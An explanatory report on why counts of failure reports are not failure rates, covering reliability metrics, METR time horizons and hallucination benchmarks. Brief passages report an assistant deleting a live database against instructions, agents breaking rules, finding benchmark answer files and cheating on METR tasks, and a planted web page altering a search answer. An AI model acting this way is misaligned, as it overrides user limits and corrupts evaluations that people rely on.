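# Judging progress in generative AI from failure reports and perceived reliability

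## What failure reports count and what reliability means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. It runs on a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data instead of from handwritten rules. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people use a language model through conversation. An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. Many of these systems count as "general-purpose AI", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Researchers and companies compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a stated way of grading the answers.

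Few users look at benchmarks; they judge AI systems by their own experience and by what they read. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, said there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. A Daily Mail headline about his death appeared just beneath it. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, opens with this story. It is a typical failure report, which here means any public account of an AI system going wrong, such as a screenshot, a news story, a court ruling, a database entry or a research paper. Working out what such reports can show about how often systems fail takes some simple multiplication and a few distinctions that people often miss in everyday talk.

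### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does those things when someone repeats the request, words it differently or changes the conditions, and how well people can foresee its failures.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference between capability and reliability with ten tasks, each tried four times. One model solves nine of the tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none. If it got worse, it might solve six tasks every time and four never, which would be a loss of capability. Or it might still solve each of the nine on some attempts, but none of them on all four. It could then do the same tasks as before, but not reliably. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to wording. It defines capability as answering at least one paraphrase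 of a question correctly, and reliable capability as answering all of them correctly.

Someone who sees a model fail once cannot tell whether the task is beyond it or a second try would have worked. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test built from elementary tasks, warns that this kind of inconsistency is likely to leave people confused about where language models are worth using.

Engineers use an older definition of reliability, which the US standards agency NIST adopts in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023): the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The conditions matter a great deal. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that two people using the same model can face different chances of failure because they ask it for different things. Zhao cites an evaluation in which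 GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who took nine in ten questions from the easier set would get about 87% right answers, while one who took nine in ten from the harder set would get about 59% from the same model.

Measured reliability is an estimate of how reliable a system is, based on a known set of trials and a stated way of grading them. Perceived reliability is how reliable people believe the system to be. Failure reports directly affect perceived reliability, but that doesn't mean anyone can calculate a failure rate from them.

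### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

The number of reports that the public should expect to see is a product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of uses in which a given failure could have occurred. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem is not exposed to invented court citations. For most kinds of harm, nobody outside the AI companies knows this number.

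The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. It is an average over everything people ask, so it can rise when users move on to harder tasks, even if the model stays the same.

Reporting probability is the chance that someone notices a failure, records it and makes it public. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six filters between a harm and a public database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise an AI system as the cause. A record must survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definitions. The losses compound, so if each filter let through half the cases that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts mix reporting probability with how widely people use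 the systems and how often a use does harm.

An invented chatbot shows what this does to a trend.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Chance that a failure becomes a report | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Expected reports | 10 | 60 | 30 |

From the first year to the second, each use of the chatbot becomes safer, with the failure rate dropping by 70%. Reports still rise sixfold, because use grows tenfold and each failure is twice as likely to be reported (10 × 0.3 × 2 = 6). Anyone following the news would conclude that the chatbot had become much worse.

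The total number of failures has still tripled, so a regulator who cares about overall harm has reason to worry more, even though an individual user has reason to worry less. The same pattern also appears in real cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that, between 2024 and 2025, the number of chatbot conversations that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among US users grew about 1.7-fold, while the number in which this could have happened roughly tripled.

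In the third year, the chatbot's failure rate and its use both double, so the number of failures quadruples. Reports of failures fall by half because journalists have lost interest and users have stopped posting screenshots.

A single year's count is no more informative, because very different failure rates can produce the same count. Sixty reports from 10 million uses are equally consistent with a failure rate of 0.03% if one failure in 50 is reported, 0.3% if one in 500 is, and 3% if one in 5,000 is. Small counts also vary by chance. When 10 reports are expected, the actual number will often be 7 or 13.

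If the probability of a failure being reported were constant, reports per use would track the failure rate, even if only one failure in a thousand were reported. But there is good reason to think that this probability both rises and falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposite pressures on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on press stories. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper gives more weight to the second pressure, but only as a suspicion, without measuring it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to help distinguish bursts of attention from changes in risk. This is sensible, though interest in a subject is only a proxy for willingness to report it.

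Older industries have the same problem, even where the law requires reporting. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but cautions that it has not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may also report more crashes because it learns of more of them. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that its side-effect reports cannot be used to establish how often side effects occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) likewise warns that the counts in its catalogue of AI agent incidents depend on who publishes and do not estimate how common a failure is.

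The US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises against using voluntary incident reports to determine trends, but calls them potentially "very effective for identifying hazards". Reports of AI failures are also useful for identifying hazards, but should not be used to determine trends.

### What one report establishes

A genuine failure report shows that a particular version of a system can fail under particular conditions. One such counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Punwasi's search shows that in late 2025 Google's system could deny a death while displaying a headline about it.

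The search does not show how often the failure happened, or whether it still occurs now that Google has moved AI Overviews to a newer model. The Star article notes that Google's system may answer the same query correctly and then wrongly seconds later. Oumi, an AI start-up that the New York Times asked to test the system, ran 4,326 searches and found 85% of the answers accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade. Punwasi's story is consistent with either figure.

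Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so striking examples of failure would keep appearing even if errors were rare. If only one search in 100,000 produced a false summary, there would still be 50 million false summaries a year. Oumi's extrapolation to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is less secure than its test, because it appears to assume that every search produces an AI Overview. Google also objects that the test questions do not resemble what people search for.

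Some reports come from people who set out to make a system fail. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a fake hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself at the top of a list of competitive eaters. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs. This showed that one invented web page can change an answer, but not how often ordinary searchers encounter planted material. Google says that most such examples involve searches people would not actually make.

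Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases, from testing to estimate how a system will perform in ordinary use, which needs cases in roughly the proportions that users bring. Testing to find faults can produce a long list even for a system that rarely fails. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

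*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, provides direct evidence that hard cases are a poor guide to how often failures occur. The researchers tried to forecast whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with each new model. For kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before gave the right direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of real conversations with the new model gave the right direction 92% of the time for the same kinds. However, one type of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as this second method had forecast.

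A lack of failure reports also proves little. A failure that occurs once in a million requests will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts, but a billion requests will produce about 1,000 cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this point about dangerous answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Differences in accuracy that look trivial matter for the same reason. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999%, which correspond to 1,000 and 10 failures over a million queries.

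### Severity is a separate question

A failure rate counts every failure equally, but users care about some failures more than others. An agent that wipes a customer database in one task out of ten thousand may be unusable, while one that formats a date wrongly in one task out of twenty is a nuisance, although it fails 500 times more often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

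Rabanser and colleagues score how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad each breach is. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

Severity also distorts the count of reports, because people report serious failures far more readily than minor ones. Suppose that a million uses of a chatbot produce 10,000 trivial slips and 20 serious errors, and that one in 100,000 of the slips and one in ten of the serious errors become public. The expected number of reports is 2.1, of which 2 come from serious errors. An update that halves the trivial slips would cut the failure rate almost in half but lower the expected number of reports only to 2.05. People who judge by the news would see no progress and miss the drop in the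 failure rate, though they would be right that serious errors were as common as before.

### Which evidence answers which question

A controlled test removes most of the uncertainty in the multiplication. The researcher chooses the number of trials, and so knows the exposure, and grades every answer, so the only uncounted failures are those the grader misses. The count then gives a failure rate for the tasks and version tested. Repeating the same task can show how dependable a system is from one run to the next. Sets of factual questions can measure how often a model is wrong and how often it declines to answer. Retrying published failures on newer models can show whether they still happen.

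Evidence from outside the laboratory is less controlled. Incident databases and news coverage show what kinds of harm have occurred and which of them attract notice. User complaints show what bothers people enough to write in. Records of real use come closest to showing the failure rate that users face, but only to those with access to them. Surveys and experiments examine perceived reliability, that is, how reliable people believe these systems are and what changes their minds. Fabricated citations are unusual because they appear in both chatbot tests and court rulings, so researchers can compare the measured frequency of this failure with its public record.

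## Tests that repeat the same task

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right, often after a single attempt at each. An accuracy of 80% does not show whether the model would fail on the same 20% of tasks on a second run.

### Two agents with the same score

Two agents can each score 80% on a benchmark in different ways. Agent A solves the same 80% of the tasks every time. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Running the benchmark once cannot distinguish them, but running it five times can.

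The two agents differ on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. For agent A, both are 0.80 for any k. For agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 0.99, while pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Outcome consistency expresses the same difference as one number. If an agent solves a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. On every task, Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

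| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Which agent is better depends on the job. A programmer who can test each attempt might prefer agent B, since at least one of five attempts will almost always produce a working program. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds unattended would be better off with agent A, provided the airline can find out which requests to keep away from the agent. High consistency alone doesn't make an agent good, because an agent that failed every task would also score 1.

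Real agents fall between A and B. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

*AI's Reliability Gap*, an Arachne Mag essay arguing that analysts neglect reliability, collects results from newer benchmarks. On a test of banking customer support, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 37% of single attempts and had a pass^4 of about 21%. After one success, the chance that the next three attempts at the same task would also succeed was therefore about 57% (21 ÷ 37). If GPT-5.5 had the same chance of success on every task, like agent B, its pass^4 would have been only about 2%.

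The essay's figures for TaxBench, a set of real tax tasks, look much worse. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 78% on single attempts, but its pass^5 is about 29%. That matches 0.78⁵, the lowest pass^5 possible with an average of 78%, and real runs would produce it only if every task were equally hard. Someone seems to have calculated the figure from the average instead of counting runs, and if so, it doesn't measure consistency.

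Pass^k is also hard to interpret on its own. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports the company's own test of 18 models on office software. The best pass^5 was 52%, again from GPT-5.5. An agent like A would get that result with 52% accuracy, and an agent like B with 88%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have done the most thorough study of the subject so far. They looked at how engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power think about reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They then devised twelve metrics for these concerns, each scored from 0 to 1.

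| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives changed conditions | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded requests, each relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
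| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance; severity of harm |

The predictability metrics are easy to confuse. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches results on average, so an agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is useless because its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and is based on the squared difference between confidence and result.

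The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The grader then checks the final state of the database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team kept only the 26 verified ones.

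Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered details such as date formats and data field names. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the run records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

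### What improved and what did not

Calibration and safety improved most. Older models often reported high confidence in tasks they had failed, while the estimates of newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were closer to their real success rates. But every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models did somewhat better. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates were consistently too low.

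Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount of money.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. A model may thus accurately estimate how many tasks it will get right without being able to tell which ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was of little practical use, because setting aside the tasks with the lowest reported confidence raised accuracy on the rest no more than discarding tasks at random. Tests of factual questions measure a related weakness, guessing when a model does not know the answer.

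Outcome consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

Most agents did well on two of the three parts of robustness, coping with faulty tools and altered formats. However, the fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the study's pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent receives an error. Only about one fault in ten would survive all three retries, so a lasting failure would affect about 2% of calls.

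Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the paraphrases in τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while an agent with the whole web to search can start in the wrong direction and never recover.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Over the period, it rose modestly on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026, none newer than Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. The dashboard lets readers compare the least and most accurate agents.

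| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The weaker agent's consistency is high largely because it fails so regularly. Even this agent has an overall score of 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. Going from 0.69 to 0.85 closes about half of the distance to a perfect score, while the difference in accuracy closes about three quarters of the distance to perfect accuracy. Reliability still lags behind accuracy on this comparison, but by less than a chart of the two scores would suggest.

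### The corrected formula and other limits

Four readers independently pointed out that an early version of the paper used a faulty formula for outcome consistency. The formula divided a measure of the spread in an agent's results by the largest spread possible at that success rate. The first measure included a standard correction for small samples, which multiplies the spread by K/(K − 1) for K runs. The ratio therefore exceeded 1 whenever the runs disagreed, and the formula turned this into a score of zero. An agent that solved a task four times out of five scored zero, as did one that solved it three times out of five. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

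Consistency scores from the early version are therefore too low, though Princeton reports that the general trend held after the correction. The new formula tends to overstate how consistent an agent would be over many runs. With only five runs, agent B will sometimes succeed every time by luck, and its expected score is about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The researchers say they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate what would happen over many more. That is reasonable when every agent gets five runs, but the scores aren't comparable with those from a test that used twenty.

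While revising the study, the team also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers in an accessible file or on websites with copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both for the final version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) on each. A different scaffold could change the results. They also relied on an AI judge to assess safety. Benchmark errors affected measured calibration, which looked better on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the original 50, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent appear overconfident.

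Differences in randomness between the older and newer models could explain some of the missing progress in consistency. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer that setting, so they ran with their normal randomness. Four of the seven models released since November 2025 were reasoning models, compared with two of the eight older ones.

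Repeating a task five times also cannot show whether a service changes from week to week. Detecting those changes requires running the same test on one released model every day.

### Success on longer tasks

Another approach is to measure how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the model takes.

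METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It has each model attempt every task six times and fits a curve of the chance of success against task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference article, gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

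| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 6.3 |
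| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Apr 2026) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

In a simple model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its chance of finishing then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon, h, is the half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/h. A 10-hour horizon at 50% implies horizons of about 3.2 hours at 80% and 9 minutes at 99%.

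Success rates in METR's fitted curves drop sooner than the simple model predicts. The model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but in the table it is between a quarter and a tenth. At those ratios, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of between one hour and 2.3 hours. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. In one range of lengths, GPT-5 never solved a third of the tasks and always solved another third, which does not fit a steady risk of failure per minute. If an agent always fails some short tasks, its success rate drops below 80% early, and if it also reliably completes some long ones, the rate takes longer to fall to 50%.

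METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of task length, and extending such a curve gives a rough idea of the 99% horizon. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% and a ratio of six, it would be less than two minutes. METR has too little data at that end of the curve to make this figure reliable.

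The 80% horizon is already sensitive to the choice of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's results on an older set of tasks, which put the model's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. After METR changed its tasks and corrected a mistake in its fitting, the 80% figure rose to 49 minutes, while the 50% figure hardly changed.

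METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and it regards measurements beyond that length as unreliable. Results also depend on how cheating is counted. METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. It considers none of these a robust measurement.

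METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so an agent with an 80% horizon of three hours would not necessarily complete four in five three-hour office tasks.

### How many clean runs are enough

A perfect record in a small test is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If an agent fails with probability f on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, a failure rate as high as about 3/n is still possible at the usual 95% confidence level.

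An agent that completes 100 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3%. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing 99.999% accuracy takes about 300,000. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so showing a rate below 1% would take about 470 runs instead of 300.

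The approximation is too pessimistic for very small tests, but the exact limits are still high. Five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, and six out of six with a rate of up to 39%. An agent that solved a METR task on all six attempts could therefore have a true success rate as low as 61% on that task. Dozens of such tasks are unlikely to all turn out this way by luck, so the overall result is more reliable than the result for any one task.

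Repeated runs of the same task are also not independent evidence about other tasks. If an agent broke no rules in five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks, counting all 130 runs as separate trials would put the upper limit on its rate of rule-breaking at 2.3%. But a task that gives the agent no reason to break a rule in the first run will probably give it none in the next four. Counting only the 26 tasks as separate trials raises the limit to about 11%. More repetitions give a better estimate of how consistent an agent is on these tasks, but estimating how it will do on new ones requires testing it on more tasks.

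Testing alone is impractical for the rarest and most serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that this testing would be unnecessary if sufficiently capable models were also reliable. An agent that solves every task on every attempt is perfectly consistent by definition, and a report of complete confidence would be accurate each time.

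The objection applies when accuracy is well below 100%. For any given accuracy, outcome consistency is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, as with agent B. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The lowest possible pass^5 also rises, from 0.33 to 0.77 and then 0.95. Repeated tests can therefore show large differences between two agents with 80% accuracy, but only small ones if both have 99% accuracy.

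The Princeton data also support the objection more than the paper's headline finding suggests. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The time horizons also support the objection. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, models will eventually be dependable on tasks of any fixed length. Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about three hours, while no earlier model in the table had one longer than 90 minutes.

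Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfectly accurate model, but say today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain true because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. While models still make mistakes, two with equal accuracy can need quite different handling. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its users can fix the fault or route those tasks to a person, but they can't do either if it fails on different tasks each time.

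Part of the correlation of 0.92 is also built into the scoring. If an agent reports 90% confidence in everything and its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, although it has become no better at recognising its own mistakes. On the dashboard, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.93 with the Brier score, but only about 0.5 with the combined consistency score and with discrimination.

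Accuracy under good conditions can also be a poor predictor of accuracy under worse ones. Arachne Mag describes a benchmark that withholds information the agent could get by asking a simulated user. Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when they had complete information, but 4% to 24% when information was missing. In another test, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96% to under 15% as the material it had to work through grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

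A defender of the objection could answer that asking a sensible question and handling a lot of material are capabilities like any other, and that better models will acquire them. That may well be right, but a company that had seen only how the agent scored when given complete information would still have been badly misled about what it was buying.

A business that gives an agent the same kind of invoice every month will get more consistent results as accuracy approaches 100%, and may eventually have little reason to measure consistency separately. But one that moves on to harder work with each new model will stay in the middle range, where agents as different as A and B can have the same score. Discrimination matters in both cases, because even an agent that fails on only one invoice in a hundred is difficult to leave unattended if its reported confidence doesn't help identify which one.

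## Error rates on factual questions

Measured rates of hallucination, in which a model presents a false or invented statement as fact, vary widely between tests of factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a rate of around 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented subjects. On a harder test, GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on had a rate of 65%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites the LongFact figure and reports the 65% rate from its own measurements.

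Both figures can be right, because researchers choose different questions and count different things as hallucinations. Studies also differ in whether the model can search the web, whether they test a bare model or the chatbot that people use, and how they treat abstention (declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know).

### Wrong answers and abstentions

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes one of the most quoted hallucination rates. It comes from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed to reward models for recognising gaps in their knowledge. Leaving aside partly correct answers, which also go into the denominator, the formula is:

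hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

The error rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly for which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate leaves out right answers, so it can be misleading.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 6 |
| Abstentions | 25 | 4 |
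| Hallucination rate | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 25% | 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 33% | 6% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 25 | 84 |

Model B gives about a quarter as many wrong answers as model A but has a higher hallucination rate, because that rate counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. B answers nearly all questions correctly, but on most of the rest it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A headline claiming that B "hallucinates 60% of the time" would overstate its error rate tenfold.

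The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model A learns the answers to 15 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 65 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, so its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 71%, though it gives no more wrong answers than before. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

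The formula is still useful for measuring how willing a model is to guess. Easy questions don't distort it, because adding 100 questions that both models get right would leave their rates at 50% and 60%. But the formula doesn't measure how many of the answers users receive will be false.

The error rate for longer answers depends on whether a researcher counts false claims or answers with at least one false claim. If each answer contains ten claims and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, the error rate is 5% by claim and about 40% by answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

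### The latest AA-Omniscience results

Version 1.1 of the test, which replaced the original in October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers every question once, without web search or other tools, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers. These are the leading results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

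| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Wrong answers (share of all questions) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Xhigh | 78% | 13% | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | 77% | 13% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | at most about 66% | below 5% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | at most about 66% | below 5% | 4% |

Some of these numbers are calculated from published ones. Subtracting Fable's net score of 67 at max effort from its accuracy of 79% leaves 12% wrong answers, out of 21% that were not right. Its hallucination rate is the share of that 21% that was wrong. Because the published figures are whole numbers, this rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, and the differences between effort settings are not meaningful. Gemini's accuracy cannot be much above 66%, because with its 4% hallucination rate it would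 then have had one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64.

Anthropic's Fable therefore looks like model B, though less extreme. It gets at least 13 more questions in 100 right than either Gemini model, but it also gives more wrong answers. If Gemini's accuracy were as high as 66%, it would give about 1.4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini would then be the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than about 1.2 times as harmful as a right answer is helpful. If Gemini's accuracy were lower, this threshold would be higher.

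Fable's results also come from more than one model. Its safeguards block some questions, which evaluators can then pass to another Claude model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its full set of tests on the earlier Fable 5.

### Hard questions, with and without web search

Chatbot users can often rely on web search, which makes many factual tests too easy. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95% of the short questions in SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's questions are thought to be faulty. Fan and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult with search.

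The 950 opening questions concern legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. An AI judge extracts individual claims, searches the web and reads the sources, including PDFs. It marks a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support what the model wrote. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and assesses the response as a whole.

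| Hallucination rate (%) | Average | Legal | Medical | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
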